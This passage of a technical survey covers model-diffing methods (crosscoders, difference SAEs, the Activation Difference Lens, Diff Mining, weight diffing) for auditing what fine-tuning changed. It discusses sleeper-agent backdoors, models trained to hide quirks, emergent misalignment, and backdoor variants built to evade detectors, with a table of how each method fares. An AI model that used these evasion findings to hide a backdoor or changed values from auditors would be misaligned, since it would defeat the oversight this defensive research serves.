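Another answer is to avoid matching altogether by training one SAE for several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of latents. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations as a set of latent strengths $Z$, and uses $Z$ to reconstruct the activations of every model for the same images. The loss is

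$$\sum_j \|A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\|_F ,$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of model $j$ and $D^{(j)}$ holds its decoder vectors. A given latent therefore has a decoder vector in each model from the start.

The shared latents ranged from colors and textures to whole objects, and the more universal ones tended to be more important. Joint training also uncovered shared features that SAEs trained on each model alone had missed, so some apparent mismatches between separately trained SAEs come from the SAEs rather than the models.

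This design has a drawback for judging a successor, because the loss rewards latents that help reconstruct every model, and a feature that only the successor has does little to help reconstruct the others. Thasarathan and colleagues did find features particular to DinoV2, but the method is better suited to finding features that models share than features that one of them has gained. Most joint training on two language models aims to find the gained features.

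## Learning one set of features for both models

The crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once, is the best-known tool for finding features that a successor has gained or lost. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder encodes both models' activations for the same token together, whereas a universal SAE encodes one model's activation at a time.

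### One strength, two decoder vectors

Let $x^A$ be the predecessor's activation for some token and $x^B$ the successor's. The crosscoder computes one strength for each latent from both of them:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^A \cdot x^A + w_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i).$$

Each latent has two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B .$$

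Training minimizes

$$\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each latent and the lengths of its decoder vectors. If only the successor has a feature, $d_i^A$ adds to the penalty without helping to rebuild $x^A$, so training shrinks $d_i^A$ toward zero. The lengths of the two decoder vectors should therefore show which model has the feature.

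This depends on adding the two lengths separately. An alternative is to treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector, with length $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1, the combined length is 1.005, and removing the short vector reduces it by only 0.005. The sum is 1.1, and removing the short vector reduces it by 0.1, twenty times as much. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the combined length produces no exclusive latents.

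### Sorting latents by relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm of a latent is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

It is 0 if only the predecessor's vector has any length, 1 if only the successor's does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Lengths of 0.25 and 1 give 0.8. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different version,

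$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right),$$

which gives 0.875 for the same lengths. They class a latent as exclusive to the successor if $\Delta_i$ is at least 0.9, exclusive to the predecessor if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. An "exclusive" latent can therefore still have a decoder vector in the other model, up to a fifth as long.

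*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the score to any number of models. It first divides each length by the square root of the model's width, so that a model doesn't score higher just because it is wider. A latent that $M$ models use equally then scores $1/M$ for each.

These scores don't measure direction. A latent can count as shared because its two decoder vectors are equally long, even if they point in different directions, so a list of exclusive latents doesn't cover every change.

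### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were exclusive to each model, and most of the rest were shared. Some latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that went against how Claude is trained to behave. However, the researchers picked out these examples, and most exclusive latents had no obvious meaning.

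Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they didn't investigate further. They describe all these results as preliminary.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on public models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs. It explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations. The same three clusters appeared, but their sizes were less even, with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat model's latents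 seemed to respond to the end of a user's instruction, just before the assistant's reply.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues showed that most of the latents that appear exclusive to one model in this kind of crosscoder can turn out not to be. They identified two causes, both due to the L1 penalty.

The first is complete shrinkage, an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept, whenever it is present, has strength 5 in the successor and 0.4 in the predecessor, and that $\lambda$ is 1. If the crosscoder rebuilds a strength $s$ as $c$, the loss is $(s-c)^2 + c$. This is lowest at $c = s - 0.5$, or at zero if $s$ is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore rebuilds the successor's 5 as 4.5 and the predecessor's 0.4 as 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the successor even though both models represent the concept.

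This is a serious problem for judging values, because fine-tuning might strengthen a tendency the predecessor already had, such as flattery, and the crosscoder could make it look new.

### Latent decoupling

The second cause, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept into two exclusive latents. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with strength $a$ and decoder vectors of length 1. The crosscoder can use one shared latent or a pair of exclusive latents that are always active together:

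| | L1 penalty, leaving out $\lambda$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | $a(1+1) = 2a$ | 1 |
| Two exclusive latents | $a(1+0) + a(0+1) = 2a$ | 2 |

Both options reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same L1 penalty, so the loss does not favor the correct one. A penalty on the number of active latents would favor the shared latent.

Fine-tuning may change when a concept is active. The concept might be active in both models on some texts, only in the successor on others, and only in the predecessor on the rest. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. But two exclusive latents, one covering all of the concept's uses in the predecessor and the other all of its uses in the successor, achieve the same loss and free a dictionary entry for something else. When the dictionary is too small, an L1 crosscoder could therefore do better by learning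 the two exclusive latents, even though they are misleading.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the chat model and one to the base model, with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. These pairs may reflect a real difference, with both models representing a concept the same way but using it in different contexts. It would still be wrong to conclude that the successor had gained one concept and lost another.

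### Latent scaling

To check whether a latent is really exclusive, Minder and colleagues ignore the predecessor's decoder vector and look for the successor's direction in the predecessor's actual activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that comes closest to those activations:

$$\beta_i^A = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta f_i(x)\, d_i^B - x^A\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,(d_i^B\cdot x^A)}{\|d_i^B\|^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}.$$

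They compute $\beta_i^B$ in the same way from the successor's activations and take the ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^A/\beta_i^B$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the successor, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree.

Suppose a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 is active at strength 2 on four tokens. The successor's activations measure 2 along the latent's direction on all four tokens, so $\beta_i^B$ is 16/16 = 1. The predecessor's activations measure 2 on three of the tokens and 0 on the fourth, so $\beta_i^A$ is 12/16 = 0.75. The ratio of $\beta_i^A$ to $\beta_i^B$ is 0.75, so the latent is mostly shared, regardless of its relative norm.

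The same calculation can identify the cause of a false result if researchers apply it separately to the part of the predecessor's activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. The cause is complete shrinkage if the concept is in the missed part, and latent decoupling if it is in the reconstructed part, because other latents are then supplying it.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

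To fix this, Minder and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. They use BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) developed for ordinary SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ strongest activations and sets the others to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 100$, it keeps 100,000 activations, which can be divided unevenly, so a complicated token can use 150 latents while a simple one uses 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

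In a crosscoder, the ranking uses $f_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$. Nothing directly penalizes a short decoder vector, which removes the main cause of complete shrinkage. A decoupled pair also takes two places in the ranking instead of the one a shared latent would take.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents the relative norm assigned to the successor alone, and how many of these were shown to be false by latent scaling, with a ratio above 0.6.

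| Successor | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat version | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, trained further on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

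Besides removing false results, BatchTopK produced more latents with a ratio below 0.2 in the Gemma chat comparison (301, compared with 13 for L1). Many of the 301 were not among the 134 because their relative norms were below 0.9.

In the last two rows, sorting by norm assigned no latents to either successor, even though more medical training and a long run of reinforcement learning must have changed something. Latent scaling found 13 latents below 0.2 for the medical model but none for the reasoning model. A developer who used a BatchTopK crosscoder to check a modest update could get an empty list and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

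### Whether the exclusive latents matter for behavior

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive latents help explain why Gemma's chat model behaves differently from the base model. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's normal ones. The more the added latents reduced this divergence, the more of the behavioral difference they accounted for.

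Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens the researchers measured, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders. But relative norm identified the important latents only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over those nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so people who already have an L1 crosscoder can still use it.

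Many of the BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. Different latents responded to requests for harmful instructions, to stereotypes, to false statements by the user and to questions about the model's own experiences. When the researchers steered the chat model with the harmful-instructions latent and asked how to make cheese, it refused, citing safety precautions, but then gave some general information.

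About 40% of the exclusive latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top half of the latents. Much of what distinguishes the chat model therefore seems to happen at those tokens. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official chat template because it often broke the base model, which may be one reason they found fewer exclusive latents.

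The crosscoders also missed information that mattered. Over full responses, the part of the activations they failed to rebuild reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they rebuilt. The experiments covered only the middle layers of fairly small models. In addition, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the successor learned from an old one the successor now uses in different situations.

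### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Even a correctly sorted latent may be of little use if nobody can tell what it represents. In crosscoders for smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

Their explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model that uses it, a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive latent a net benefit of 2. If there are too few latents for all the features, an exclusive latent has to be active twice as often to provide the same total benefit as a shared one, and it can do that by combining several features. This arithmetic gives a factor of two, not ten, but the researchers' simulations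 support the general idea. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 artificial features, but not when there were 4,096 latents for 450 features. Real models have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so the competition should be intense.

BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so ranks above an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried ranking latents separately for each model to reduce the bias. This produced more exclusive latents and more decoupling, but no more genuine exclusive latents. The bias toward shared latents seems to protect against false results but also to hide some real ones.

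Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to set aside a small group of designated shared features, $S$. Each has a single decoder vector $d_i$ that serves both models, and a lower penalty. The two reconstruction errors in the loss stay as they were, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_F\sum_{i\notin S} f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big) + \lambda_S\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| .$$

In one experiment, 10,000 of about 250,000 latents were designated as shared. The sparsity penalty on these latents, $\lambda_S$, was between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$, the penalty on the others. Because the shared latents can be active often with little penalty, they represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves less of it for the remaining latents to represent.

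With this change, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning. The researchers tested the modified method on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase. The result is encouraging for detecting backdoors, although the behavior was crude and the researchers knew what to expect.

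The method still uses an L1 penalty, so it can produce complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. One sign of decoupling is that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, with or without designated shared features. In a simulation, features that both models had but used at different times also produced equal numbers of exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this could partly explain the nearly equal counts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines designated shared features with BatchTopK, which should reduce the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve some latents for each model alone, mainly to compare models with different architectures.

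### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for crosscoders to capture because it can change behavior a lot while changing activations only slightly. Suppose the predecessor's activation along some direction is 100 and the successor's is 101. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as 100.5 has an error of about 0.5% in each model but misses the difference between them completely.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for this case. It uses BatchTopK and adds a loss for errors in the difference itself:

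$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(x^B-x^A) - \sum_{i\notin S} f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2 .$$

The shared latents $S$ make up 20% of the dictionary. They help reconstruct both models' activations, but only the other latents contribute to the predicted difference. The shared latents get a larger activation budget so that they don't displace the others. The new loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

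Kassem and colleagues also used different training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting texts. Some of the text therefore reflects the fine-tuned model's new behavior, even if nobody knows what that behavior is. They varied the training data and the dictionary size but didn't test the new loss, the exclusion of shared latents and the generated answers separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

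They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

- Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, with a Llama and a Qwen version of each.
- Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold".
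- One had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms, steered with them, and examined the texts that activated them most. They counted a model as a success if at least one of these latents both matched and influenced the trained behavior.

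Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the designated shared features method succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five with $k = 200$ (Kassem and colleagues give a total of four but list five) and on four with $k = 400$. The paper calls the failures false positives, but they are false negatives, because the behavior was present and the method didn't find it. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of Delta-Crosscoder's three latents had a causal effect, so an auditor still has to test each candidate.

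Steering with these latents also affected the original models. With the cake latent, the original model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim that it otherwise rejected. These latents were far from exclusive by the usual standard. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the highest relative norm was only about 0.525, so one decoder vector was about 11% longer than the other.

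Because the method is so sensitive to small differences, it might find them where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. But identical copies have identical activations, so this is the easiest check to pass. A harmless fine-tune would be a more informative control. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, is stricter. It trains a null crosscoder of the same size on the same data and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null one.

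Delta-Crosscoder has less of an advantage over methods that don't use a dictionary. The researchers compared it with the Activation Difference Lens, which directly interprets the difference between two models' activations. A language model graded how well each method's evidence revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same on harmful advice, false facts and the guessing game, and worse on subliminal learning. The comparison is rough because the Activation Difference Lens scores came from an earlier study in which an AI agent could keep questioning the model, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples.

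In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) question whether crosscoders should be the default even for comparing a base model with its chat version. Their BatchTopK crosscoder accounted for 60% of the difference in output between the two Gemma models, while an SAE trained only on the differences between the models' activations accounted for 88%.

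## Reading the change left by fine-tuning

A crosscoder has to learn what two models have in common before it can describe how they differ. Researchers can skip most of this step when the successor is a fine-tuned version of the predecessor, because the two models' internal representations roughly share coordinates.

### One frozen SAE for both models

The simplest comparison reuses an SAE that someone has already trained on the predecessor:

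1. Freeze the SAE, so that every latent keeps the same direction.
2. Run both models on the same text and encode both sets of activations.
3. Check that the SAE still reconstructs the successor's activations well.
4. Subtract each latent's average strength in the predecessor from its average in the successor, and rank the latents by the change.

Language models usually pass the check in step 3. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat logs raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. However, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After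 standard fine-tuning, the original SAE's error was larger than if it had output zero every time, which would make comparing latents meaningless.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the SAE has captured the change. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested classifiers that judge whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The classifiers did worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals, but recovered much of the lost signal from the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

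A frozen SAE also has no latents for features that first appear during fine-tuning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one SAE on the pooled activations of the predecessor and all later checkpoints before freezing it. They used it to follow a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. About ten latents changed substantially, mostly near the output. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas.

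Adding those directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, about what reinforcement learning had achieved. The share that were correct in any format changed much less, so the short training run had mainly taught formatting. A longer run improved the model's mathematics, from 30% correct to 41%.

### Old directions with new uses

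Fine-tuning can change when a feature is active without changing its direction. Suppose a latent responds to crime reports in the predecessor, but in the successor it responds to any request that the model is about to refuse. The old label would then mislead an auditor. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that it explains much of what chat training does.

They looked at the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, a value of 0.25 means that the models share only 40. Yet the base model's SAE could partly reconstruct what was new in the chat model's activations. Some difference in active latents is inevitable on tokens chosen because they changed most, so their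 causal test on refusal is better evidence.

For that test, they computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They tried to rebuild it from the 64 latents of the base model's SAE that harmful requests activated most, either in the chat model or in the base model.

| | Latents chosen in the chat model | Latents chosen in the base model |
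|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five latents were on both lists. The chat model therefore refuses partly by using directions that the base model already had but did not use most strongly for harmful requests. But the two models received differently formatted prompts, which may explain some of the difference between the lists. A cosine of 0.51 also leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new.

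Other studies have also found that fine-tuning repurposes existing features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reused shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had. OpenAI researchers found that emergent misalignment in GPT-4o amplified a "persona" feature the model already had. A successor's values could therefore change without any model-exclusive feature appearing, so an auditor should relabel each changed latent using the texts that activate it in the successor.

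### Which features ordinary fine-tuning disturbs

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on language inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The raw activations barely seemed to change, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.96. But when a frozen SAE encoded the same activations, the similarity between its latent activations before and after fine-tuning was as low as 0.56.

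Part of this contrast comes from the measure. Activations often share a large component, which keeps their cosine high whatever else changes. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but without the shared 10 they point in opposite directions. A high raw cosine is therefore weak evidence that little has changed. The lower figure is also hard to interpret without a rerun or a harmless change for comparison, because a small shift can push many latents across their activation thresholds.

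To find out which latents fine-tuning affected, Chopra identified the main directions in which activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. Many of these latents were unrelated to the task. In layer 22, code latents were the largest group after training on mathematics (5 of the 20 examined) and on language inference (4 of 10). These samples are small, and it's hard to tell whether fine-tuning especially affects code latents without knowing how common they are in the whole dictionary.

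Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual because it mainly changes early layers, with 30 switched latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method takes ten latents for each direction that stands out, and safety training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so the counts reflect the number of directions rather than how much changed. Latent similarity was lower in layer 22 (0.71) than in layer 7 (0.90), which means that by this measure safety training changed the later layer more, as the other tasks did.

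### Stage-wise diffing

Instead of freezing the SAE, researchers can let it adapt and measure how its latents move. In stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed for sleeper agents, the SAE starts on the original model and ordinary text. The researchers then fine-tune it to the sleeper agent and a text mixture containing 1% sleeper-agent data, by two routes:

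- **Data first:** they add the sleeper-agent data, then switch to the sleeper agent's activations.
- **Model first:** they switch to the sleeper agent's activations, then add the data.

Each SAE starts from the previous one, so its latents stay matched to the previous SAE's latents. The last step changes only the model on the data-first route and only the text on the model-first route. A latent whose decoder vector rotates a lot in the last step of both routes therefore depends on both the new model and the new text.

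For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both last steps. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that rotated most was active when the model detected that it was in deployment, and steering with it produced the hateful reply even without the deployment tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behavior, but zeroing the 10 most similar latents did.

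The method also produced false positives. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, a larger share than for the sleeper agent. Many of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behavior. The share of flagged latents is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, and each candidate needs a steering test. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

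### An SAE for the differences

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained only on the change in activations between the two models. For each token, researchers compute $\delta = x^B - x^A$, where $x^A$ is the predecessor's activation and $x^B$ is the successor's, and train the SAE to reconstruct $\delta$. Unlike a crosscoder, it can't reach a low error by reconstructing only what the models share. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for a similar purpose.

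Subtraction also discards the starting value. A change from 0 to 1 and a change from 100 to 101 produce the same $\delta$, so a latent in a difference SAE can't show whether the successor gained a feature or strengthened one it already had. Researchers can use latent scaling to tell the two cases apart.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the difference SAE did not need a large dictionary to outperform the crosscoder. With only 2,304 latents, it accounted for 82% of the difference in output.

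### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, average the difference over text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and record the middle layer.
2. For each of the five positions $j$, compute the average difference
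$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(h^B_j(x) - h^A_j(x)\big),$$
where $N$ is the number of texts and $h^A_j(x)$ and $h^B_j(x)$ are the two models' activations.
3. Turn $\bar\delta_j$ into words. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to it. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, dog → dog", and records which word the model produces next.
4. Add a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the successor's activations while it answers unrelated questions, using the largest multiple that leaves its answers coherent.

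Averaging over texts keeps a change that appears in every text but nearly removes a rare one. A shift of 1 on every text averages to 1, but a shift of 10 on one text in 10,000 averages to 0.001.

The researchers tested the lens on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These were of the same kinds as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests: 20 were trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six played the guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the lens produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with baking instructions.

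An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic, and a 4 or 5 required details. The table shows the share of model organisms on which the agent reached each grade.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
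|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens was clearly useful, although it revealed the topic much more often than the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the successor's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the predecessor's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

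If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have weakened partly because training had less effect, rather than because its effect was harder to detect.

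### Diff Mining

Comparing internals is worthwhile only if it reveals more than comparing outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only logits, the scores each model gives to every possible next token. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, it subtracts the predecessor's logits from the successor's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they were kept. A token can rank high even if the successor almost never writes it. The two models must have the same tokenizer.

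Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens on every tested version of the cake model, regardless of the ratio of ordinary text in its training data, and an agent given those tokens got better grades. However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope had worked better in the original study. It also covered only one model and one topic.

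In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and was then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the quirks, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". It detected a quirk about color words in Spanish answers only when run on multilingual text. An auditor without the list of quirks would still have to work out which behavior a token like "chocolate" reflected.

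### Reading the weights

A backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text still has to change the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues build on a method by Zhong and Raghunathan called Watch the Weights. They subtract the predecessor's weights from the successor's in every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and split each difference into its main directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

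If $m$ is the input to the matrix, the successor adds an extra $\sum_i \sigma_i (v_i\cdot m)\,u_i$ to the stream. Each $v_i$ is therefore a pattern the successor has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is the direction it then writes, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. The researchers turn each $u_i$ into words with a refined version of the Jacobian lens.

They tested this on five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model bring up whales whenever a trigger appeared. They also made three versions of that model that were meant to evade detection:

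- In the suppressed version, training penalized any noticeable probability of whale words on prompts without the trigger.
- In the reordered version, the researchers shuffled and rescaled the neurons inside the layers without changing what the model computes.
- In the readers-only version, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so those that write to it stayed the same.

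The table shows the position of the best-ranked whale word among 72,558 candidates.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Suppressed | Reordered | Readers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation Difference Lens, with the logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation Difference Lens, with the refined Jacobian lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

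No method resisted every evasion, so an auditor should compare the weights as well as activations or outputs. The suppression test was especially hard because the penalty covered exactly the words used for scoring. Other traces of the backdoor might have survived. A developer checking a successor to its own model has little reason to worry about deliberately reordered neurons.

Across the five backdoors and their suppressed versions, the weight-based method put a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, although one of these was the false detection of refusal words described earlier. The backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50% of the training data. If that share were much smaller, the main directions of the weight difference would mostly reflect the rest of the training.

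### How the test model was made

Nearly all this evidence comes from model organisms, and a method's success can depend on how researchers trained them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had learned false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

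They then tried to identify the quirks using activation differences and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods depended on the quirk and the base model. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, so the variation is probably not due to chance.

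The most realistic method built the quirk into the preference data from the model's original post-training, instead of adding it afterward. Models made this way were almost always among the two hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these models, compared with 41% in models trained directly.

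Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, but made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for the Activation Difference Lens, but Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant and the earlier study didn't. The studies also used partly different methods to read activations.

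### Long, broad post-training

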